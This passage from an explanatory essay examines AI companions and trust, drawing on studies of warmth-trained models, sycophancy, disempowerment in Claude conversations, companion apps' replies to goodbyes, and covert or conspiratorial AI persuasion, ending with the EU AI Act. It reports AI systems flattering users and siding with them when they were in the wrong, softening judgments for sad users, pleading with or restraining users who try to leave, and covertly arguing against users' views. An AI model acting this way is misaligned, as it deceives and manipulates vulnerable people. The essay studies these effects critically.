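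De Freitas takes a different view from the reviewers. According to Harvard D3, he calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant replies and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. He also separates secure attachment, which can make people more resilient, from a dysfunctional kind that brings anxiety. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes the term "digital attachment" for a lasting emotional bond with something that responds, or seems to, and distinguishes it from addiction and from a one-sided bond with a celebrity.

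The dispute over addiction is similar. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed users' accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* and distinguished people absorbed in role play, people attached to a companion and people who can't stop asking questions. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that these users described established symptoms of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit. That is good evidence that some people have lost control of their use. But people who describe themselves as addicted will naturally describe symptoms of addiction, so their accounts can't show how common addiction is or whether a clinician would agree that they have it. Even talking to a chatbot every night for reassurance may be a harmless habit.

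Attachment is also normally to a particular individual. A child who has lost her father in a crowd isn't comforted by another man. The evidence conflicts on whether attachment to chatbots is this specific. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of companion apps talk once a week to a plain chatbot built for the study. By the third week, people had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions, which suggests that users bring much of the relationship with them and might transfer it to another product. Yet many of the Replika users who lost their companions in 2023 stayed on the forum to ask for them back, even though they could have downloaded a different app.

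## Does feeling understood make people trust a chatbot too much?

Suppose Ruth keeps using the chatbot that comforted her and starts asking it about her mother's will. If her trust is well calibrated, she will rely on it for topics where it is usually right and check its answers on other topics. Her trust is badly calibrated if she believes everything it tells her or ignores it when it is right.

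Suppose the users of a plain chatbot can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, so they accept both equally often. The chatbot answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and users accept 60 per cent of its answers. The company then makes it warmer. It now answers only 70 per cent of questions correctly, but users accept 80 per cent of its answers.

| What happens to an answer | Plain chatbot | Warm chatbot |
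|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the user accepts it | 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% | 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% |
| Wrong, and the user accepts it | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% |
| Correct, and the user rejects it | 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% | 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% |
| Wrong, and the user rejects it | 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% |

Accepted errors double, from 12 to 24 per cent of all answers. The rise in acceptance alone would have raised them to 16 per cent, and the fall in accuracy alone to 18 per cent. But users of the warm chatbot also accept more correct answers, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. Ruth may do better with the warm chatbot if she is asking about recipes, but if she is asking how long she has to contest the will, one wrong date could outweigh the benefit of many right answers.

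The remedy isn't necessarily less trust. If users of the warm chatbot accepted 95 per cent of its correct answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, accepted errors would fall to 6 per cent of all answers. They would still accept 72.5 per cent of its answers overall, more than users of the plain chatbot do.

The example assumes that people can't tell which answers are wrong, that warmth makes a chatbot less accurate, and that warmth makes people more likely to accept what the chatbot says. Researchers have tested these assumptions, though mostly in separate studies.

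### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, gave 410 American adults a 40-question quiz, with questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice in fact came from people who had taken the quiz before. Both the advice and the participants' first answers were right about 62 per cent of the time.

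When the advice contradicted them, participants switched answers 58 per cent of the time, but their accuracy hardly changed (from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent), so they must have switched to wrong answers nearly as often as to right ones. Participants who happened to get better advice weren't significantly more willing to take it, and participants took about as much advice in the second half of the quiz as in the first.

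This fits the assumption in the example, but the participants had little chance to do better. Nobody told them which answers were correct, and a country's population is hard to guess. Ruth is in much the same position with a legal deadline, which she can't test as she could a spreadsheet formula.

Colombatto and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people take more advice from a chatbot if they think it has a mind. They asked participants how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Its average rating was 59 out of 100 for states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for experiences, such as happiness and fear. Participants who credited it with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with a greater capacity for experiences took slightly less.

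Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often (−0.10). People who often used companion apps thought ChatGPT was more conscious but took less of its advice.

These results count against the fear that people will follow a chatbot's advice because they think it has feelings. If Ruth believes that her chatbot misses her while she is at work, that alone may not make her accept the date it gives for the will. But feeling understood could still affect her trust, because she might take the chatbot's insight into her grief as a sign of intelligence and so expect it to know the law. The quiz couldn't test this, because its advice was only the name of a country, which couldn't have made anyone feel understood. The findings are also correlations, and people may give more weight to a chatbot's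 apparent feelings when they ask about a marriage than when they ask about Colombia.

### Training a model to be warm

There is good evidence that making a model warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself.

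The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine before and after this training. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

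The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, her relationship with the model or how much was at stake. When the user said she was sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When she expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. So if Ruth writes that she is feeling low and wrongly says she has a year to contest the will, a model trained this way is especially likely to agree with her.

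Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. When three of the models were instead trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and, except for the smallest, of broad knowledge, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities in general. A company that ran only those tests could therefore miss the problem. The warm replies were shorter, but that explained little of the difference. When the researchers only instructed models to be warm, accuracy also fell, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

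For sad users, at least, accuracy falls about as much as in the invented example. But the models date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues used one fairly simple kind of training. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would make it less accurate. A skilled therapist can be warm and still tell a client that she is mistaken. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind disagreement. Nobody knows how large the effect is in today's chatbots, whose makers may already use some of these methods.

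### Softer judgments for lonely users

Researchers can't look up the answers to much of what people ask when they confide in a chatbot. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each model's responses to the same post presented in two ways. They used 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. They first asked the model to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then gave it the same post as a message from the user.

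In one case, a juror recognised the defendant as someone unpleasant from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the others towards a conviction. When the juror was someone other than the user, the model called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, it only noted that jurors should be impartial. When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad lately, it wrote that it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

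Seven models withheld between 28 per cent (Claude) and 46 per cent (Llama) of their critical judgments when they were addressing the person being judged. Some of this may be due to the set-up, because the researchers explicitly asked for a comment on the narrator but did not add a similar request to the user's message. The tests of emotion avoid this problem because they compare users' messages with and without a description of the user's mood. Describing the user as lonely raised the share of these cases in which the models withheld criticism by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 10 for distress and 8 for joy.

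The models often avoided the question instead of siding with the user. Li and colleagues also tested 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions. GPT-4o opposed only a few of them when asked for an independent view, and on those few it became far more likely to take no position if the user was distressed. Ruth may find such a reply thoughtful and balanced, so she is unlikely to notice that anything is missing.

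Claude changed little when its instructions described the user's mood, but when a distressed user described her feelings herself, it withheld criticism in a further 16 per cent of cases. Both versions of the study measure how consistent the models' judgments were, not how accurate. The models disagreed widely about the same posts, with Qwen judging the narrator in the wrong 58 per cent of the time and Claude 94 per cent, so some of the criticism they withheld was probably undeserved. A friend might also reasonably wait a day before telling a distressed person that she had behaved badly, but a chatbot usually doesn't return to the subject unless the user raises it again.

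### Trusting the chatbot that agrees

The best-known research on whether people trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. News stories often quote 50 per cent and 1,604 participants, which are figures from an earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that covered two of the three experiments. Both percentages appear to be differences in percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher.

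The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The Decoder describes one in which somebody had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

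Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such replies do. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants then answered on seven-point scales:

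| Affirming replies minus critical replies | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, labelled as from AI or a person (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

"Repair" here means apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's behaviour. People who got affirming replies were 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to do this than people who got critical ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation.

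People still preferred the affirming chatbot. In the first and last of these experiments, they rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher, and they were 13 per cent more willing to consult it again. In the imagined dilemmas, they gave more trust to the reply most people would have considered mistaken. A similar share of participants used words such as "objective" or "fair" for the affirming chatbot and for the critical one.

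The experiments compared affirmation with outright disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly. When participants described their own conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so someone who decided not to apologise after the chat may have been right.

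The most useful result on whether feeling understood affects trust is one that Cheng and colleagues treat as a side issue. They wrote some of the chatbot's replies in a neutral style and others in the tone of a close friend. The chatbot's verdict changed people's minds, but the friendly tone made no significant difference to whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends.

Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had broadly similar results. Warmth raised people's sense of being understood much more than it raised their reported reliance on the chatbot. So the weakest assumption in the invented example is that warmth greatly increases acceptance. Agreement seems to have a much larger effect than tone. The two are hard to separate outside an experiment, because warm models agree more and people who feel a chatbot has taken their side may well say it understands them.

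### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement to a chatbot in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

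They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. In Ruth's case, a chatbot might wrongly convince her that her colleagues despise her, decide for her whether her sister is a bad person, or write a message that she sends to her sister and then regrets.

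The researchers usually couldn't see whether such things had happened, so they mostly rated the potential for them. They rated the potential for distorting someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, as severe in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). They found severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

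Some users treated Claude as an authority. Most of them addressed it as a mentor or an expert, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this was role play, and the classifier also picked up conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. Other users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send whatever Claude wrote. A few came back to complain that the message "wasn't me".

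The study also links these patterns to feeling understood. On the researchers' attachment scale, "you understand me better than anyone" is an example of moderate attachment. Conversations with stronger signs of attachment more often had the potential to disempower the user, and more often showed signs of having done so. Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing Ruth's situation outside an experiment. But the finding is a correlation, and a personal crisis might make someone both more attached and more willing to be told what to do.

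### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues use the example of a doctor to explain the difference between having the power to mislead someone and harming them. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what he knows about his own health, so she has a great deal of power to mislead him. Whether she harms him depends on how she uses that power. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a user that her boss is plotting against her, she might dismiss the claim or resign the next morning, and the transcript would look much the same in either case.

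The researchers found some signs of actual effects. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have done something they regretted. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back to tell it. But the classifiers make mistakes, and they processed each conversation separately. The study also doesn't show what these users would have done without Claude, since someone convinced that her neighbours are spying on her may find confirmation elsewhere.

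The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it got one far less often. We would expect this pattern if people mark a conversation down only for mistakes they have noticed, and it is one reason training on approval can encourage flattery. However, few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual.

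### Trust without understanding

People can reasonably trust things that don't understand them. Parents are right to rely on a thermometer that has proved accurate, and drivers on a good route planner. Ruth can rely on a chatbot in the same way for anything it reliably gets right. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered, since she can still get where she wants to go.

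Trusting a chatbot too little is also a problem. In the invented example, the correct answers that users of the plain chatbot reject make up 32 per cent of all its answers. Participants in the population quiz did no harm by rejecting 42 per cent of the advice that contradicted them, because that advice was no better than their own guesses. A current chatbot would get nearly all of those questions right, so rejecting that many of its corrections would be a mistake.

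But the comparison with an instrument also shows what is wrong with a flattering chatbot. A good thermometer gives the same reading whether the parent is calm or terrified, and regardless of the temperature she hopes to see. If it read lower for frightened parents, they couldn't rely on it even if it were right on average. Ibrahim and colleagues found this kind of error in their warm models, which were least accurate when the user was sad or already believed something false. A chatbot's average score on a medical exam is therefore weaker evidence than Ruth might think of how reliable it will be on a bad night.

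People also know what an instrument can measure, so nobody expects a good thermometer to measure blood pressure. A chatbot's range is harder to judge because it answers questions about grief and inheritance law in the same fluent prose. Its inference about the carnations and Mother's Day is very weak evidence that it would give Ruth the right deadline for contesting a will.

### Does it help to say "this is a machine"?

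A common proposal is to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar idea in their second experiment, with 801 people. Everyone read a reply written by a model, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that it came from AI.

The AI label made people more sceptical. They rated the reply's quality 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale, their willingness to return to its source 0.67 points lower, and their trust in its integrity 1.09 points lower. But the label had no significant effect on whether they thought they had been in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, and affirming replies influenced them about as much whatever the label. As in the population quiz, people's stated trust was a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them.

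The test was limited to one label on one reply about an imaginary dilemma, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the label had no effect. But Cheng and colleagues note that other researchers have also found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. A reminder may also fail to stop people from attributing a mind to an AI system. *The Embodied Hijack*, an article on how human psychology responds to AI, cites research in which people kept doing so after researchers had told them the system was artificial.

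Even if a reminder reduced users' trust in a chatbot, it might not help them tell when the chatbot was wrong. Suppose that, in the invented example, a reminder cut acceptance of the warm chatbot's answers from 80 to 60 per cent, for right and wrong answers alike. Accepted errors would fall from 24 to 18 per cent of all answers, but accepted correct answers would also fall, from 56 to 42 per cent.

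People who are told "this is a machine" also don't learn how often the machine is mistaken. The label might even make them trust it more, because many people think of machines as impartial. In the labelling experiment, affirmation had a stronger influence on participants who saw their adviser as more objective. If Ruth thinks a machine has no reason to take her side, she may give its agreement more weight than her sister's.

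A more useful warning would describe the particular weakness. Cheng and colleagues suggest telling users about sycophancy itself, and Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems one capacity at a time instead of as minds or mere machines. Ruth's chatbot might show a notice that it tends to agree with what users already think, or link to the official page on contesting a will next to any date it gives. These studies didn't test such notices, so it isn't clear that the notices would work better than a label. Ruth could also ask about the deadline without mentioning how she feels or what she thinks the date is, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made fewer mistakes when questions left out such details. But if her chatbot keeps notes on her, it may already have a record that she is sad.

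## When does a show of understanding become manipulation?

Misleading someone is not always manipulation. A chatbot that gives Ruth the wrong deadline for contesting the will has misled her, but so would an out-of-date leaflet, which nobody would call manipulative. People who call an influence manipulative object to how it works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the line where many people would, saying that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation uses deception to avoid that scrutiny.

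But people also manipulate with the truth. A man who wants his sister to sell the family home might mention their mother's fall on the stairs whenever his sister is tired. Philosophers have therefore offered broader accounts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online services, define manipulation as hidden influence, which steers someone's decision without her noticing, usually by exploiting a weak point in how she decides. Others think the weak point matters more than the secrecy, so taking advantage of someone's grief, loneliness or good manners is manipulation even if she can see it happening. Still others say manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect.

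Three replies to Ruth show how these accounts differ. One night the chatbot asks what her mother was like, and she writes about the garden for half an hour and sleeps well. On another night, it tells her that her colleagues are cold and never cared about her. It says this because training on users' approval happened to favour replies that take the user's side. On a third, she says she is going to bed, and it answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

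| Is it manipulation? | Warm question that helps | Flattery that training favoured | Plea not to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| If manipulation is hidden influence | Partly: she can't see why the chatbot is warm | Yes, though nobody set out to hide anything | Hardly: its aim is obvious |
| If it is exploiting weakness | No: it responds to her grief without taking advantage of it | Yes: it works on her wish to be in the right | Yes: it works on her pity and good manners |
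| If it is bypassing reason | No: she isn't making a decision that needs argument | Partly: it offers a reason, but one selected to please her | Partly: it offers a reason, but a false one |

Most people would find the plea the most manipulative of the three, yet the test of secrecy gives the weakest grounds for saying so. A defender of the test could reply that the company's interest in longer chats is hidden. But the same interest may also be behind the warm question, which helped Ruth.

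The test of exploitation fits the three cases best, but it requires us to distinguish responding to a weakness from exploiting it. A nurse who speaks gently to a frightened patient is responding to his fear, but unlike a swindler's victim, he would be glad of what she was doing if he understood it. To apply the test to Ruth, we need to know what she wants from the chatbot and whether she gets it, and we may not be able to learn that from a transcript.

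Much kindness, such as a hand on the shoulder, bypasses reason harmlessly. The philosopher Moti Gorin has also argued that people can manipulate others with good arguments. And if "I need you" were true, it would give Ruth a good reason to stay up, so the plea is close to an ordinary lie.

### Can anyone manipulate without meaning to?

If manipulation requires intent, the flattering reply about Ruth's colleagues isn't manipulation. The model may not want anything, and the company wanted good ratings and wasn't trying to start a quarrel in Ruth's office. Something can influence a person without manipulating him, as when a beautiful sunset leads a man to propose marriage.

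The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of a woman who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. She does it to make them feel guilty, though she would sincerely deny this. So a person may manipulate others without knowing it. But this woman still has a motive, and it isn't clear that a language model has any.

Michael Klenk, who works on the ethics of technology, has proposed a standard that suits chatbots better. On his account, manipulators are careless, because they choose a way of influencing people that works, without caring whether it helps people see what reasons they have. This is like Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, with indifference to other people's reasons instead of indifference to truth. A company could manipulate people in this sense without wishing anyone harm. If it rewards a model for approval, discovers that this produces flattery, and carries on because the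 ratings are good, it is choosing replies purely for their effect.

How much intent matters also depends on why we are asking. Ruth wants to know which replies to be wary of, whether or not anyone planned them. The model that learned in training to single out gullible simulated users would be just as dangerous to real ones, even though nobody told it to. A court deciding whether to punish a company has more reason to ask what the company intended or knew.

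### Replies to a goodbye

The plea in the example comes from a real companion app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what such apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three datasets, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. An app therefore often receives a signal that a user is about to leave, and can reply once more before they go.

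The researchers tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app, and judged whether each was manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies was judged manipulative.

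The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all 1,200 replies, but with Flourish included it would be 31 per cent. Since the researchers scripted the goodbyes, neither figure measures how often real users get such a reply.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. They then tried five of them on people, with the results in the last two columns:

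| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages after the goodbye | Seconds after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
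| Pressing the user for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraining the user, in words | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some replies must fall under more than one tactic. The most common tactic is also the mildest. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of affection, and a stricter definition of manipulation that excluded such replies would give a lower total.

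The audit also can't show who was responsible for the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users write many of Character.AI's characters. Somebody may have wanted a possessive boyfriend who grabs people by the arm. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai, which has described selecting replies that keep users coming back, had the lowest rate of the five, so selecting for retention doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that begs people to stay.

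### What kept people talking

In the experiment, 1,161 people talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, chose one of three goodbyes and got one of the replies in the table. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than Jessie's neutral goodbye did. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best, raising the average number of messages people sent after the reply from 0.23 to 3.60. This increase is almost sixteenfold mainly because people hardly ever wrote again after the neutral goodbye. The hint kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer.

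Participants then rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote a quick objection and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. But in a later experiment, the hint made people more curious without making them expect more enjoyment from carrying on.

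The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". So a company that counts messages as a sign of interest would be counting a lot of people who were trying to leave.

The hint of "one more thing" is a good test of the accounts of manipulation because it is so mild. It exploits curiosity, which is hardly a weakness, and appears to offer the user a reason to stay. But that reason is false, because a language model that writes "one more thing" typically hasn't come up with one yet, just as it typically hasn't picked an object in a game of twenty questions. It makes something up if the user asks.

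In the later experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. That counts against the idea that these tactics depend on feeling understood, since people can hardly have felt very close to Jessie after five minutes. But even fifteen minutes is short, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might respond to "I need you" with the guilt that the researchers didn't find. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiments don't show how well such replies work on someone who actually needs to go to sleep.

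In the final study, 1,137 people read one exchange from an imaginary app and rated what they would do, on scales from 0 to 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 60 after the pressure to answer, 70 after the plea and 74 after the verbal restraint. They were also more willing to warn others about the app after those three tactics. The hint produced no significant backlash on any measure, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would drop the pleas and keep the hint, the tactic that held people longest.

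Some participants in the earlier experiment discussed it on Reddit afterwards. One said Jessie reminded him of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left her, and another was reminded of some former friends. These participants found Jessie's manner repellent. A few posts are weak evidence, but they fit the suggestion that people who have known someone with an intense fear of being left will recognise that manner.

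### Does rapport give a chatbot power over beliefs?

Critics worry more about what a trusted chatbot could make people believe than about the loss of eighty seconds. Chatbots can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people about 13 points and elite competitive debaters about 8. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After another eight hours with a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4 points behind.

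The models also beat professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21p more.

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in messages more than five times as long as the debaters'. When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words and made it wait 90 seconds before each one, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. The limits also lowered people's ratings of its arguments by 12 points and their sense of being understood by 7, so rapport may have contributed. But human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive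 than those who relied on facts.

These persuaders were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The researchers accept that relationships can make messages more effective, so the study can't rule out that Ruth's chatbot has influence over her that a debater lacks. It does show that a chatbot can be very persuasive without a relationship.

It is also hard to say whether this was persuasion in Simon's sense. The models gave reasons, and people were free to reject them. But nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. False claims were about as closely linked to opinion changes as true ones.

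*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of experiments, in which models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs. People argued into a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people argued out of one. As with the affirming replies about people's quarrels, liking and trusting the chatbot did not mean it was right. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and correcting people afterwards reversed the effect.

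People who project a mind onto a chatbot may even be harder for it to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. If that is right, Ruth may defend her colleagues less firmly against a program than she would against her sister, because she doesn't think the program has a mind to convince.

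### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers choose. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to bring the topic up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this works. First, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built with web search, voice and other standard features. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so in passing, when a relevant subject such as jobs or personal finances came up. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation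 about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, and the true effect may have been zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a fuller measure of opinion, the hidden argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation a shift of 0.36.

After five weeks, only a third of the people using the hidden version had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw a mention. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect. Even if the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who did see one, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 / 0.60), only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem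 to persuade people much less than an argument does.

The comparison does favour the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when they asked people again five to ten months later. Some of the hidden arguments may have worked for a while and worn off before the final survey, but weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no significant effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

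This is good evidence against the common fear that a company could slowly change its users' politics through remarks they hardly notice. Tadepalli (2026) argues more generally in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking persuasive effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world.

The experiment provides much less evidence about hidden influence on the subjects that people confide in chatbots about. In an additional test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and gave some of them a version with hidden instructions to present it favourably. Those instructions shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can change opinions when the conversation is about the subject of the slant. Ruth rarely mentions basic income, but she talks about her sister most evenings, so a chatbot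 with a slant against her sister would have frequent chances to influence her. Nobody has run an eight-week experiment on that, and it would be hard to justify one.

### What the law forbids

Lawmakers in several places now treat simulated closeness or hidden influence as a legal matter, and they have had to take positions on some of these disputes.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To be banned, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that result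 from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act takes a middle position on whether manipulation must be intended. The word "purposefully" suggests that it must, but the ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Those techniques could include the kind of flattery Ruth received.

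The requirement of significant harm leaves far more room for dispute. De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of manipulative techniques, but a company could reply that 80 seconds of extra conversation harms nobody. The second ban also doesn't mention grief or loneliness, the weaknesses a companion chatbot can most easily exploit.

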